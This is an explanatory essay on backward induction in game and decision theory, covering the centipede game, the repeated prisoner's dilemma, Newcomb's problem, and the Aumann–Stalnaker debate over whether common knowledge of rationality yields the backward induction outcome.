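# Backward induction in sequential games and the challenge from timeless and updateless decision theory

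## What do backward induction and the main decision theories tell an agent to do?

Backward induction is a method for solving finite games and decision problems with sequential choices. The analyst works out what a person would do at each of the last possible choices, then moves back one step at a time to the start, treating every later choice as settled. Game theorists apply it to threats, price wars and bargaining. Economists and engineers use the same procedure, called dynamic programming, to find the best plan for a single decision maker.

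Backward induction looks like ordinary foresight, but in some games it leads two players to give up most of what they could have had, even though both can see this coming. Some game theorists therefore question whether rational players must reason this way, even when they know each other to be rational. A more radical response is to reject the idea that an agent should choose afresh at every point. Defenders of resolute choice hold that an agent can have good reason to carry out an earlier plan simply because she adopted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory also reject fresh choice, in different ways. Understanding what they reject requires knowing how backward induction works and what makes a choice best under the two standard decision theories.

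### Trees, policies and empty threats

A game tree is a diagram of everything that could happen in a game. It branches from a single starting point. At each branching point, called a node, either one agent chooses or the outcome is random, with stated probabilities. Every path through the tree ends in a list of payoffs, one per player. The payoffs represent everything a player cares about, so if Ann would be sorry to leave Bob with little, her payoffs already reflect that. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, defines a game of perfect information as one in which whoever is choosing knows every earlier move, so nobody moves in secret or at the same time as someone else.

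A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, specifies a choice for every node at which the agent could have to move, including nodes the agent would never reach by following the policy. Two players' policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by switching policies while the other player's policy stays the same.

Nash equilibrium is too permissive for games in which people take turns. In an example from Kamiński's *Backward Induction* (2017), a man with a gun stops you in a dark street, asks for $100, and promises to shoot himself if you refuse. If you pay, your payoff is 1. If you refuse and he shoots, you both get 0; if you refuse and he doesn't shoot, you get 2 and he gets 1. There is a Nash equilibrium in which you pay because he would otherwise shoot. Given his policy, you do best to pay, and given that you pay, his policy does not lower his payoff. But the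 threat is empty, because once you have refused, he is better off not shooting.

In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed subgame-perfect equilibrium as a remedy. A subgame is what remains of a game from some node on, treated as a game in its own right. A pair of policies is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The equilibrium with the gunman fails this test because, in the subgame after you refuse, he gets 0 from shooting and 1 from not shooting.

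Backward induction finds these equilibria. For a finite game of perfect information it runs as follows:

1. Take any node after which the game ends, whatever the mover does.
2. Find the action there that pays the mover most, and record it.
3. Remove the node with its branches, and put in its place the payoffs to which the recorded action leads. At a chance node, put in the average of the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.
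4. Repeat on the smaller tree until a single list of payoffs remains.

The recorded actions make up a policy for each player. If no actions tie, the result is the same whichever final node the analyst picks first. If two actions tie, the analyst has to run the rest of the procedure separately for each. Kamiński notes that in finite games of perfect information, the solutions are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

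Backward induction is uncontroversial in many games. In one, two players take turns naming whole numbers, each from one to ten higher than the last, and whoever reaches 100 wins. The winning strategy is easier to find by reasoning backward from 100 than forward from the first move. A player who says 89 can win, because the opponent must then name a number from 90 to 99, each of which is within ten of 100. By the same reasoning, a player who says 78 can reach 89, a player who says 67 can reach 78, and so on down to 1. The first player can therefore guarantee a win by starting with 1 and naming the next number in this sequence on each turn.

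The problem is step 3, which assumes that everybody can predict what the mover would do at the removed node, and that the prediction stays the same however the players got there. A player can safely rely on this in a zero-sum game, where an opponent's mistake can only help them, but in other games such a mistake can leave them worse off.

### Why Ann stops at once

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. Passing raises their combined payoff, but a player does better by stopping if the other would stop next. In a version with four nodes, Ann moves at nodes 1 and 3 and Bob at nodes 2 and 4. If both always pass, Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5. The table follows the order of the calculation, from the last node to the first.

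| Node | Mover | Payoffs from stopping (Ann, Bob) | Mover's payoff from passing, given the later choices | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bob | 3, 6 | 5 | Stop |
| 3 | Ann | 4, 3 | 3 | Stop |
| 2 | Bob | 1, 4 | 3 | Stop |
| 1 | Ann | 2, 1 | 1 | Stop |

At node 4, Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so he stops. Ann therefore gets 4 by stopping at node 3 and 3 by continuing, so she stops there. Bob foresees this at node 2 and stops, because he gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing. At node 1, Ann then gets 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing, so she stops immediately. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although they would have received 6 and 5 if both had continued at every node.

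Every outcome from node 3 onwards is better for both players than the one they get. Passing leaves Ann worse off only if Bob stops at node 2, and then she loses just one unit. Bob would gladly promise to pass there, but Ann would have no reason to believe him, since he expects to lose by keeping the promise.

Ann stops at node 1 in every Nash equilibrium of this game, so subgame perfection does not change the outcome, but it does constrain what the policies prescribe at nodes that are never reached. Suppose Ann's policy is to stop at node 1 but pass at node 3, and Bob's is to stop at both his nodes. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because Ann would lose a unit by passing at node 3. Nobody gets to node 3, but the backward induction argument depends on the players believing that Ann would stop there. A theorem by Robert Aumann and a long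 dispute concern whether they must believe this when their rationality is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on).

### The last round

The prisoner's dilemma produces a similar loss without any sequence of moves. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other. With Ann's payoff first in each pair:

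| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Ann defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates cooperation: it is better for her whatever Bob does. The same holds for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had cooperated.

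People who will meet again can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, but this doesn't help Ann and Bob if they know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round 10 there are no later rounds to affect, so they face the ordinary dilemma and defect, whatever happened before. In round 9 they know that their choices won't change what happens in round 10, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they finish with 10 each instead of 50.

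The players choose simultaneously within a round, so the basic algorithm does not strictly apply. It can be adapted by removing a whole round at a time and replacing it with its equilibrium payoffs. Steven Kuhn explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* that when the number of rounds is fixed and known, constant defection by both players is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. He also reports an observation, which Gregory Kavka seems to have made first, that the players need not know exactly when the game will end. If they have common knowledge of some upper limit on its length, the argument can start from that limit. The argument does not work for an infinite series of rounds, because there is no last round to start from.

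### From Zermelo to Rosenthal

In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) found no backward induction in the German text of the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess, although textbooks often trace the method to it. Zermelo asked what makes a position a winning one, and how many moves a player in such a position needs to force the win. He argued that the player needs no more moves than there are positions in the game, since a player who reached the same winning position twice could have played the first time as she did the second. This argument ignored the possibility that the opponent would also play differently, a gap that László Kalmár filled some fifteen years later. The earliest proof by backward induction that Schwalbe and Walker identify, with some caution, is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book on game theory,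 published in 1944.

Selten's 1965 definition gave backward induction its modern standing, but he was also among the first to be troubled by what the method implies. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagines a chain with branches in twenty towns and one potential competitor in each, who decide in turn whether to enter. A competitor who stays out gets 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If a competitor enters, the chain can accommodate it, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war that leaves both with 0. In the last town the chain has no reason to fight, because there are no later competitors to deter. The same reasoning then applies to the nineteenth town, and so on back to the first. Every competitor enters, the chain never fights, and it collects 40, when successful deterrence could have brought it up to 100. Selten thought that a sensible chain would fight early on, and concluded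 that explaining how people behave requires a theory of limited rationality.

Rosenthal, whose 1981 paper contains the original centipede game, instead located the problem in players' certainty about each other's moves. He had been asking people about a simpler game, in which you either take a sure sum of money or let a stranger decide what you both get. She can give you a million dollars and herself one dollar, or give both of you nothing. Under backward induction, you let her decide whenever the sure sum is below a million. Nearly everyone Rosenthal asked would accept some smaller sure sum instead. He considered this reasonable, since one can never be certain what another person will do, and proposed that players assign probabilities to each other's future moves, as they would to chance events, and then work backwards.

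Small doubts can grow quickly under this treatment. In his centipede game, Rosenthal supposes that players are more likely to make the better choice the more they gain by it. At the last node, the mover passes with probability 0.1. This slightly reduces the expected loss from passing one node earlier, so the probability rises to 0.22 there and to about 0.36 at the node before that. Working backward, passing becomes certain well before the induction reaches the first node. Rosenthal chose the error rule behind these numbers for illustration, but doubts can compound under other rules too. The induction alone therefore does not force Ann to stop at once, though she will if she is also certain that Bob will maximise at every node and that he is certain of the same about her.

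### One agent's tree

Rosenthal's proposal turns a game into a problem for a single decision maker, who faces chance instead of an opponent. The case for working backwards is strongest in such problems. Suppose a woman looks for work over three years. Each year she gets one offer, which is equally likely to be a good job that pays 10 a year or a bad one that pays 4. If she accepts a job, she keeps it until the end of the third year.

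In year 3 she should take any job, so reaching that year without one is worth 7 on average. In year 2 a bad job brings in 8 over the two remaining years, which is more than 7, so she should take it. Reaching year 2 without a job is worth the average of 20 and 8, or 14. In year 1 a bad job is worth 12, which is less than 14, so she should turn it down and wait.

Comparing whole policies ex ante, before any offer has come in, gives the same answer. Accepting the first offer, whatever it is, yields 21 on average. Holding out for a good job in years 1 and 2 yields 21.75. The policy from backward induction yields 22, and no other does better. Choosing well at each node and choosing the best policy at the outset give the same result whenever, as here, the agent's later probabilities are her earlier ones conditional on what she has since observed, and her payoff on one branch does not depend on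 what she would have done on another.

### Two meanings of "best"

In step 2 of the algorithm, the mover takes the best action. When the agent is unsure about the state of the world, the best action is usually the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities have to depend on the action in some way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it. She ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The phrase "makes more likely" can be read in two ways.

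Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent weights each state S by its probability conditional on the act A:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she weights it by the probability that S would obtain if she were to do A:

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would obtain) × u(A and S)

The two theories recommend the same act to the student, because studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it. Their recommendations can differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that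 box, and nothing otherwise.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows CDT reasons that her choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If p is her probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. She therefore takes both, however good the predictor is.

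For an agent who follows EDT, the predictor's accuracy matters. Call it q, and suppose it is the same for both kinds of forecast. Then

- one box is worth 1,000,000q;
- both boxes are worth 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000.

One box is worth more when 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, so the two theories conflict once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a predictor that is right 95% of the time, which makes one box worth 950,000 and both worth 51,000.

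Schwarz also gives the arguments on each side. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, which looks decisive if the aim is to get money. Defenders of taking both answer that the one-boxers were lucky to be offered more money. Business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers too, but it does not follow that buying a business-class ticket would make anyone rich. They also argue that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted you to do well would advise you to take both, whatever she saw. Philosophers remain divided after more than fifty years.

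Many people who would take one box find EDT's advice hard to accept in a different example. Suppose smoking did not cause cancer, and a gene caused both cancer and the wish to smoke. Schwarz gives cancer a probability of 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for everyone else, with a utility of −10 for cancer and 1 for the pleasure of smoking. The evidential expected utility is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. So EDT advises against smoking, although by assumption smoking does no harm.

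Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that Newcomb's problem is common in ordinary life, because the forecast can come from watching someone similar make the same decision instead of from a predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Ann receives 5 if Bob cooperates, which she cannot influence, and a further 1 if she defects. These amounts correspond to the million and the thousand in Newcomb's problem. Lewis shows that the theories conflict when the average reliability of the forecast exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For Newcomb's problem r is 0.001, which gives 0.5005 again. For Ann and Bob r is 1/5, so an evidential reasoner cooperates once she is more than 60% confident that the other will choose as she does, though Lewis himself would have defected however alike the players were.

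Each agent in these examples chooses only once. Weirich allows that a follower of CDT who foresaw Newcomb's problem might benefit from cultivating a disposition to take one box, since the predictor would then put the million in. On Weirich's account, this preparation is rational, but taking one box when the choice arrives is still irrational. An agent who plans ahead by CDT may therefore want to become someone who later acts against it. In Newcomb-style cases with several stages, the decision tree itself contains this conflict.

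## Does common knowledge of rationality lead players to the backward induction outcome?

In Rosenthal's analysis of the centipede game, Ann does not stop immediately because the players have small doubts about each other. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that if players have no such doubts, because their rationality is common knowledge, a finite game of perfect information ends as backward induction predicts. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee this outcome. Both proofs are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what Bob would believe if Ann did something he had been certain she would not do.

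### What Aumann proved

Aumann's model consists of a set of possible states. Each state specifies a policy for every player, so it determines what everyone would do at every node, including nodes that play never reaches. Before play begins, a player may be unable to tell some states apart. She knows something if it is true in every state she cannot rule out. She always knows her own policy.

A player is rational at a node if there is no other policy that she knows would give her a higher payoff from that node on. This is an easy standard to meet. If Ann suspects that stopping would give her a higher payoff but isn't sure, she still counts as rational when she passes.

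In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) distinguishes two ways of being rational in the game as a whole. A materially rational player chooses rationally at those of her nodes that play reaches, while a substantively rational player does so at all her nodes, even those she knows play will never reach. If Ann stops at once, play reaches none of Bob's nodes, so he is materially rational whatever his policy is. He is substantively rational only if he would have chosen rationally at nodes 2 and 4.

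The 1995 theorem covers finite games of perfect information in which no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. In these games, if it is common knowledge before play begins that all players are substantively rational, then every player has the backward induction policy.

The proof follows the algorithm and adds a piece of knowledge at each step. In the centipede, Bob's rationality settles his choice at node 4. The argument for node 3 also requires Ann to know that he is rational, and the argument for node 2 requires Bob to know that she is rational and that she knows he is. Node 1 requires one more layer of knowledge. Longer games need more layers, and common knowledge supplies enough for any finite game.

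### The last node that play could reach

Much of the criticism of this theorem concerned its use of choices at nodes that the players know they will never reach. In his 1998 paper, Aumann showed that the backward induction outcome of the centipede game can be derived without them. He assumed only that material rationality is common knowledge at the start of play.

Consider all the states in which this assumption holds, and find the last node that play reaches in any of them.

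- Suppose it is node 4. Bob is rational there, so he stops and Ann gets 3. Ann knew this when she passed at node 3, where she could have had 4. She was therefore irrational at a node that play reached, which contradicts the assumption.
- Suppose it is node 3. Everyone then knows that play will go no further. When Bob passed at node 2, he knew that Ann would stop and leave him with 3, and he could have had 4.
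- Suppose it is node 2. When Ann passed at node 1, she knew that Bob would stop and leave her with 1, and she could have had 2.

Only node 1 remains, so Ann stops there. The same reasoning works for a centipede of any length. If some later node were the last one play could reach, the player who moves just before it should have stopped. The proof does not concern what players would do at nodes that play does not reach.

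It matters, though, at what moment one assesses a player's knowledge. Aumann illustrates this with a centipede that has no node 4, so that if Ann passes at node 3 she gets 3 and Bob gets 6. There are three states:

| State | Ann at node 1 | Bob at node 2 | Ann at node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Pass | Pass | Stop |
| Y | Stop | Pass | Pass |
| Z | Stop | Stop | Pass |

Before play begins, Bob cannot tell X from Y, and Ann cannot tell Y from Z. Suppose the actual state is X. Bob passes at node 2 and gets 3, when he could have had 4 by stopping. At the start he did not know that stopping would be better, because in state Y Ann would pass at node 3 and he would get 6, so he is rational given what he knew then. But Ann stops at node 1 in state Y, so once play has reached node 2, Bob can rule out Y. Aumann's proof works only if a rational player uses what she has learned by the time she chooses.

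The proof also depends on the difference between knowledge and belief. In Aumann's models, knowledge is never wrong, so if Bob knows that Ann will stop at node 1, she does. Suppose instead that he only believes it with probability 1, because he thinks that she is rational and that she expects him to stop at node 2. If she passes, he has to form new beliefs, and his old ones place almost no limits on them. He might now expect her to pass again at node 3, and so pass himself. If Ann foresees this, she does well to pass at node 1 and stop at node 3, which gives her 4. Both players have acted rationally, and each was certain at the start that the other would. Asheim (1999) notes in *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction* that common belief in rationality does not yield backward induction in the centipede if the players are only assumed to hold it at the start, a condition that Elchanan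 Ben-Porath had studied.

### What should Bob think if Ann passes?

Suppose Ann passes at node 1. Backward induction tells Bob to stop at node 2, because Ann would stop at node 3. But he has just seen her make a move that backward induction rules out. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, give two possible explanations: Ann may have made a mistake, or she may doubt that Bob is rational or that he expects her to choose well at her next node. In either case rationality is no longer common knowledge, so Bob can't rely on that assumption to predict her next move.

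Ann's reason for stopping at node 1 depends on what Bob would do at node 2. So the argument relies on how people would behave after a move that no rational player makes if the argument is sound. Ken Binmore raised this problem, called the backward induction paradox, in 1987. By 1989, Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit with Robert Sugden had published their own versions.

Reny and Bicchieri argued that the backward induction argument fails if the players know too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a three-node centipede game, in which Ann moves at nodes 1 and 3 and Bob at node 2. Ann will stop at once if both players are rational, each knows that the other is, and Ann knows that Bob knows that she is. If she passed, Bob could suppose that she had underestimated him and still expect her to stop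 at node 3.

If Bob also knows what Ann knows, he can go through her reasoning and conclude that she will stop at node 1. If she passes, he has to give up at least one of his assumptions, because together they imply that she would stop. With this one extra layer of knowledge, he can no longer say what he would do at node 2. Reny later argued that common knowledge of rationality can hold at every node only in trivial games, where backward induction play reaches every node.

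According to *Grappling With the Centipede* (Rabinowicz, 1998), the standard objection is that backward induction requires players to hold two unreasonable expectations: that everyone would act rationally at every node that play could conceivably reach, and that everyone would remain confident of this whatever happens. Someone who has behaved irrationally for a long time may have become less disposed to behave rationally, and those who have watched her have reason to be less confident that she will.

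Aumann considers the paradox unsound and regards his 1998 proof as a way around it. He also insists that his 1995 theorem does not cover what players would do if play left the backward induction path. Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that this admission is fatal to Aumann's case, because a player can judge whether a move is clever only by considering what would have happened if she had made another. If the theorem does not cover what would happen after Ann passed, it cannot show that she is right to stop.

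Suppose that in the centipede game Ann thinks Bob would pass at node 2 with probability p. If she passes, planning to stop at node 3, she gets 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3p on average. This is more than the 2 she gets by stopping at once if p is greater than 1/3. Yet Aumann's proof that she stops at once does not use p.

Binmore points to a Nash equilibrium of the three-node game in which Ann stops for certain and Bob would pass with probability exactly 1/3. Bob loses nothing by this policy, since play never reaches him, and Ann does equally well by stopping or passing. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality gives us no reason to dismiss this equilibrium. Ann stops, as she does under backward induction, but she would have been no less rational if she had passed. He also doubts that more elaborate formal work will settle the dispute. He thinks the proofs are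 usually correct but the models are wrong, because they leave out irrational behaviour, and a rational player has to consider how others would respond to it.

Ann's position is stronger than this suggests if she is certain that Bob would stop. But Binmore argues that she needs a reason to be certain. Common knowledge of rationality can't provide one, because it would no longer hold if she passed.

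### Opposite theorems from the same definition

At a round-table discussion, Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution, and Stalnaker stated that it does not, although they appeared to be using the same definitions. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern (2000) traced the disagreement to how they read the conditional "if a player were to reach a given node, she would be rational there." Halpern proved both results in a model that allows either reading. For Stalnaker's argument, he used a variant of Stalnaker's 1996 model that departs as little as possible from Aumann's.

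The game has three nodes, with Ann moving at nodes 1 and 3 and Bob at node 2. The two players always get the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. Stopping gives each of them 2 at node 1, 1 at node 2 and 0 at node 3. If both always pass, each gets 3. Under backward induction, both players always pass. Ann would pass at node 3 because she prefers 3 to 0. Expecting this, Bob would pass at node 2 to get 3 rather than 1, so Ann passes at node 1 to get 3 rather than 2.

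There are five states:

| State | Ann at node 1 | Bob at node 2 | Ann at node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Stop | Stop | Pass |
| w2 | Pass | Stop | Pass |
| w3 | Pass | Stop | Stop |
| w4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| w5 | Pass | Pass | Stop |

Ann always knows the actual state. Bob does too, except that he can't tell w2 from w3. Suppose the actual state is w1, in which Ann stops at once and both players get 2. Both know that the state is w1, so everything true in w1 is common knowledge.

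Ann is rational to stop at node 1, because she knows that Bob would stop at node 2 and leave her with a payoff of 1. The game ends there, so both players are materially rational, and this is common knowledge. Yet they miss the backward induction outcome. Common knowledge of material rationality therefore guarantees that outcome in the centipede game, but not in every game.

Whether the players are also substantively rational depends on Bob's plan to stop at node 2. On Aumann's reading, we judge this plan by what Bob knows in w1. He knows that Ann would pass at node 3, so he knows that passing would give him 3 and stopping only 1. He is therefore irrational at node 2, so w1 is not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem.

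On Stalnaker's reading, one judges the plan by what Bob would know if play had reached node 2. To represent this, Halpern adds a selection function. Given a state and a node, it picks out the state that would have been actual if play had reached that node. It has to follow three rules:

1. Play reaches the node in the selected state.
2. If play already reaches the node in the original state, the function selects that same state.
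3. From the node on, everyone's policy in the selected state is the same as in the original one.

Starting from w1, the function selects w2 as the state that would have held at node 2, because only w2 fits the rules. The first rule requires that Ann passed at node 1, and the third requires that Bob still stops at node 2 and that Ann would still pass at node 3. For node 3, the function selects w4, because both players must have passed and Ann must still pass again.

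In w2, Bob can't rule out w3, where Ann would stop at node 3 and leave him with 0. He no longer knows that passing is better than stopping, so stopping is rational for him. Ann is rational at node 3 too, because in w4 she passes and gets 3. Both players are therefore rational at every node on Stalnaker's reading, and this is common knowledge in w1. Yet Ann stops at once, and they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they could have had.

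This outcome depends on a change in Bob's beliefs. In w1 he is certain that Ann would pass at node 3, but if she passed at node 1, he would start to think that she might stop at node 3. Ann knows that he would stop at node 2, so passing at node 1 would be a mistake, which would give him some reason to think she might make another. But he could equally take her pass as a sign that she is hoping for the 3 they both want. The rules for the selection function allow him to be suspicious but do not require it.

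Halpern restores the backward induction result by adding a fourth rule. If a player thinks after a surprise that others might continue in a certain way, she must already have thought this possible in the original state. Bob breaks this rule because in w2 he thinks Ann might stop at node 3, which he had ruled out in w1. With the fourth rule, common knowledge of substantive rationality leads to backward induction on Stalnaker's reading as well. Bob could expect another continuation after a surprise only if he had thought it possible from the beginning, and common knowledge of rationality had already excluded it.

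Halpern points out that the rule lets players discard possibilities after a surprise but not add any, so it is weaker than a ban on changing one's mind. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which players' beliefs about how others would continue do not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the contrast between Aumann and Stalnaker in terms of quantifiers. Aumann requires a single state of knowledge by which a player's choices at all her nodes are rational, whereas Stalnaker allows a different state for each node.

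### Being certain only about the future

When Bob reaches node 2 of the centipede, he needs to predict Ann's next choice, but he doesn't have to believe that her last one was rational. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, therefore replaced common knowledge of rationality with forward knowledge of rationality. Players who move last are rational, those who move just before them are rational and know this, those who move before that are rational and know all of this about everyone who comes after them, and so on back to the start. Nobody has to know whether earlier moves were rational. For simplicity, they treat each node as belonging to a separate player, so Ann at node 1 and Ann at node 3 count as two people.

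They proved that forward knowledge of rationality is sufficient for backward induction. They also proved that it is the weakest sufficient condition that can be stated purely in terms of who is rational and who knows it. Any such condition that guarantees backward induction in all games with a given order of moves implies forward knowledge of rationality. So when players depart from backward induction, the first mover either is irrational or does not know that everyone after her will be rational.

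A small example shows how much weaker this condition is than common knowledge of rationality. Suppose there are two possible states, and the first of two players makes the best move in one and a foolish move in the other. The second player would choose rationally in both, but can't tell which state is actual. The second player therefore never knows that the first is rational, so rationality is not common knowledge in either state. But in the state where the first player makes the best move, she is rational and knows that the second player will be, which is enough for the backward induction outcome.

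Several other theorists have defended versions of the same idea. *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta, 2024) explains that Andrés Perea justifies backward reasoning by rationality together with a common belief in future rationality. In his account, players at every point predict each other's choices from what remains of the game and ignore how they got there. The title of a 2009 paper by Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper, *Keep 'Hoping' for Rationality*, describes Bob's attitude well. Ann may have blundered at node 1, but he expects her to choose rationally from now on.

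This repair avoids Reny and Bicchieri's contradiction because Bob can believe both that Ann has passed and that she will be rational from node 3 on. It also rules out Halpern's example, because there Bob thinks at node 2 that Ann might stop at node 3, which would be irrational.

But Bob now has to ignore evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls common knowledge of future rationality a limited and perhaps implausible way of revising one's beliefs, since players have to treat every node as if it were the start of a new game. This may be acceptable after one unexpected move, but it is much harder to accept in a hundred-node centipede game when Ann has already passed twenty times. Bob must still be certain that she will stop at her next opportunity, as he was the previous twenty times. By then, most people would have concluded that Ann tends to pass and will probably do so again.

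A different approach lets Bob learn from what Ann has done, but requires him to interpret it charitably. Someone strongly believes that a player is rational if they keep believing it until they observe something that contradicts it. Ann's pass at node 1 does not contradict her rationality, because she may have expected Bob to pass at node 2. Bob can therefore keep believing that she is rational and that she believes he is too, and conclude only that she has misjudged what he will do next. He still expects her to stop at node 3, so he stops at node 2. Ann can follow this reasoning, so she stops at node 1. By 2012, Pacuit and Roy were describing common strong belief in rationality as most theorists' favoured basis for backward induction.

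This kind of reasoning is called forward induction, because players explain earlier moves to predict later ones. It supports the same path of play as backward induction, but not always the same choices off that path. The difference doesn't affect whether Ann stops at node 1.

### When stopping ends the game

Rabinowicz accepts that the standard objection has force in general, but defends backward induction for games he calls BI-terminating, in which the backward induction move at any node ends the game. The centipede game is BI-terminating, but the ten-round prisoner's dilemma is not, because a player who defects in round 1 still has nine rounds to play.

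In the centipede game, players reach the backward induction outcome if they start with a common belief in rationality and keep it as long as nobody makes an irrational move. The argument doesn't depend on what happens to this belief after an irrational move, and it doesn't assume that a player who has moved irrationally will choose rationally at her next node.

The argument again works backward, but considers only play without irrational moves. If play reaches node 4 without an irrational move, Bob stops, because stopping gives him more. If play has reached node 3 without an irrational move and it is rational for Ann to pass, then the common belief would still hold at node 4 after she passed, and Bob would stop there. Ann can foresee this, and she would lose a unit by passing, so passing is not rational, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction arises if we assume that it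 is rational for Bob to pass at node 2 or for Ann to pass at node 1, so Ann stops at node 1.

It matters here that stopping ends the game. The payoff from stopping is then fixed, whatever anyone would have believed afterwards, so the payoff from passing can be compared with it. Halpern's game shows what can go wrong otherwise. Backward induction requires Ann to pass at node 1, but her payoff from passing depends on Bob's reaction. If passing is irrational, Bob may lose confidence in her and stop at node 2, which makes passing irrational. If passing is rational, Bob keeps his confidence and passes too, which makes passing rational. Each supposition confirms itself, so the argument can't establish which is correct.

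Even in the centipede, the second assumption requires a lot of Bob. In the case that Ben-Porath's condition allows, Ann passes because she expects this to confuse Bob, and that expectation makes her pass rational. Bob had been certain that she would stop, so to satisfy the assumption he would have to recognise that her move was rational and go on trusting her. If he can't tell a rational surprise from an irrational one, the defence doesn't apply. But it does avoid the least plausible part of Aumann's account, in which players stay confident in everyone's rationality however much evidence they see against it.

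### Knowledge as a commitment

Binmore had long argued against Aumann's claim that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), he conceded that one can justify the claim by giving "knowledge" a suitable meaning.

Weymark (2021), in *Vaihinger's Fictionalism Meets Binmore's Knowledge-as-Commitment*, explains the distinction Binmore came to rely on between knowledge-as-certainty and knowledge-as-commitment. Knowledge-as-certainty is Binmore's name for the traditional philosophical view of knowledge as justified true belief. Under knowledge-as-commitment, to know something is to act as though one could not be wrong about it. A scientist may treat a model this way while using it, although she is aware that it is only an approximation.

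Suppose Bob's knowledge that Ann is rational is a commitment of this kind. If she passes at node 1, he continues to act as if she were rational, without asking whether he was wrong about her. He expects her to stop at node 3, so he stops at node 2. Ann can count on this, so she stops at node 1.

On this reading, Aumann's conclusion holds for players who commit in advance to certain beliefs about each other and do not revise them during the game, so the dispute is no longer about logic. Whether that commitment is wise is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the opponent. If a chain has already fought ten price wars, the next competitor has good reason to abandon the assumption that the chain never fights.

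### Games with hidden information

The backward induction algorithm applies only when players can see every earlier move and know each other's payoffs. In other games, a surprising pass by Ann could also mean that she knows something Bob doesn't, or wants something he didn't expect her to want.

Catonini and Penta extend backward reasoning to these games with a method they call backwards rationalizability, which eliminates policies in rounds. A policy survives a round only if, at every point in the game, it is a best response to some belief about how the others will continue. That belief may include only continuations that survived the earlier rounds. Players need not explain how play got to this point, so Bob can believe that Ann will choose sensibly from now on even if she would never have got here by choosing sensibly. After an unexpected move, he may also believe anything about her private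 information.

In one example, Ann and Bob each own an indivisible good of size 1 or 2, and neither knows the size of the other's. Ann first decides whether they will barter or produce something together. If they barter, each decides whether to offer an exchange. Making an offer costs less than 1/2, and they swap goods only if both offer. If they produce, each gets three quarters of the combined size of the two goods, minus a cost between 1/4 and 1/2.

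The argument starts with the barter stage. An owner of a good of size 2 never offers it, because the best she could get is another good of size 2, and she would have paid for the offer. An owner of a good of size 1 can work this out. Only other owners of goods of size 1 might accept her offer, so she has nothing to gain from making one, and nobody trades.

At her first choice, Ann chooses production if her good has size 1, because bartering leaves her with 1 and production gives her at least 1.5 minus the cost, which is more than 1. If her good has size 2, her choice depends on what she believes about the size of Bob's good. Bartering leaves her with 2. Production gives her 2.25 minus the cost if his good has size 1, which is less than 2, and 3 minus the cost if his has size 2, which is more than 2. If the cost is 0.4, for example, she should choose production if she thinks it at least 20%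 likely that Bob's good has size 2. Backward reasoning does not settle her choice in this case, because it does not determine what she believes about Bob's good.

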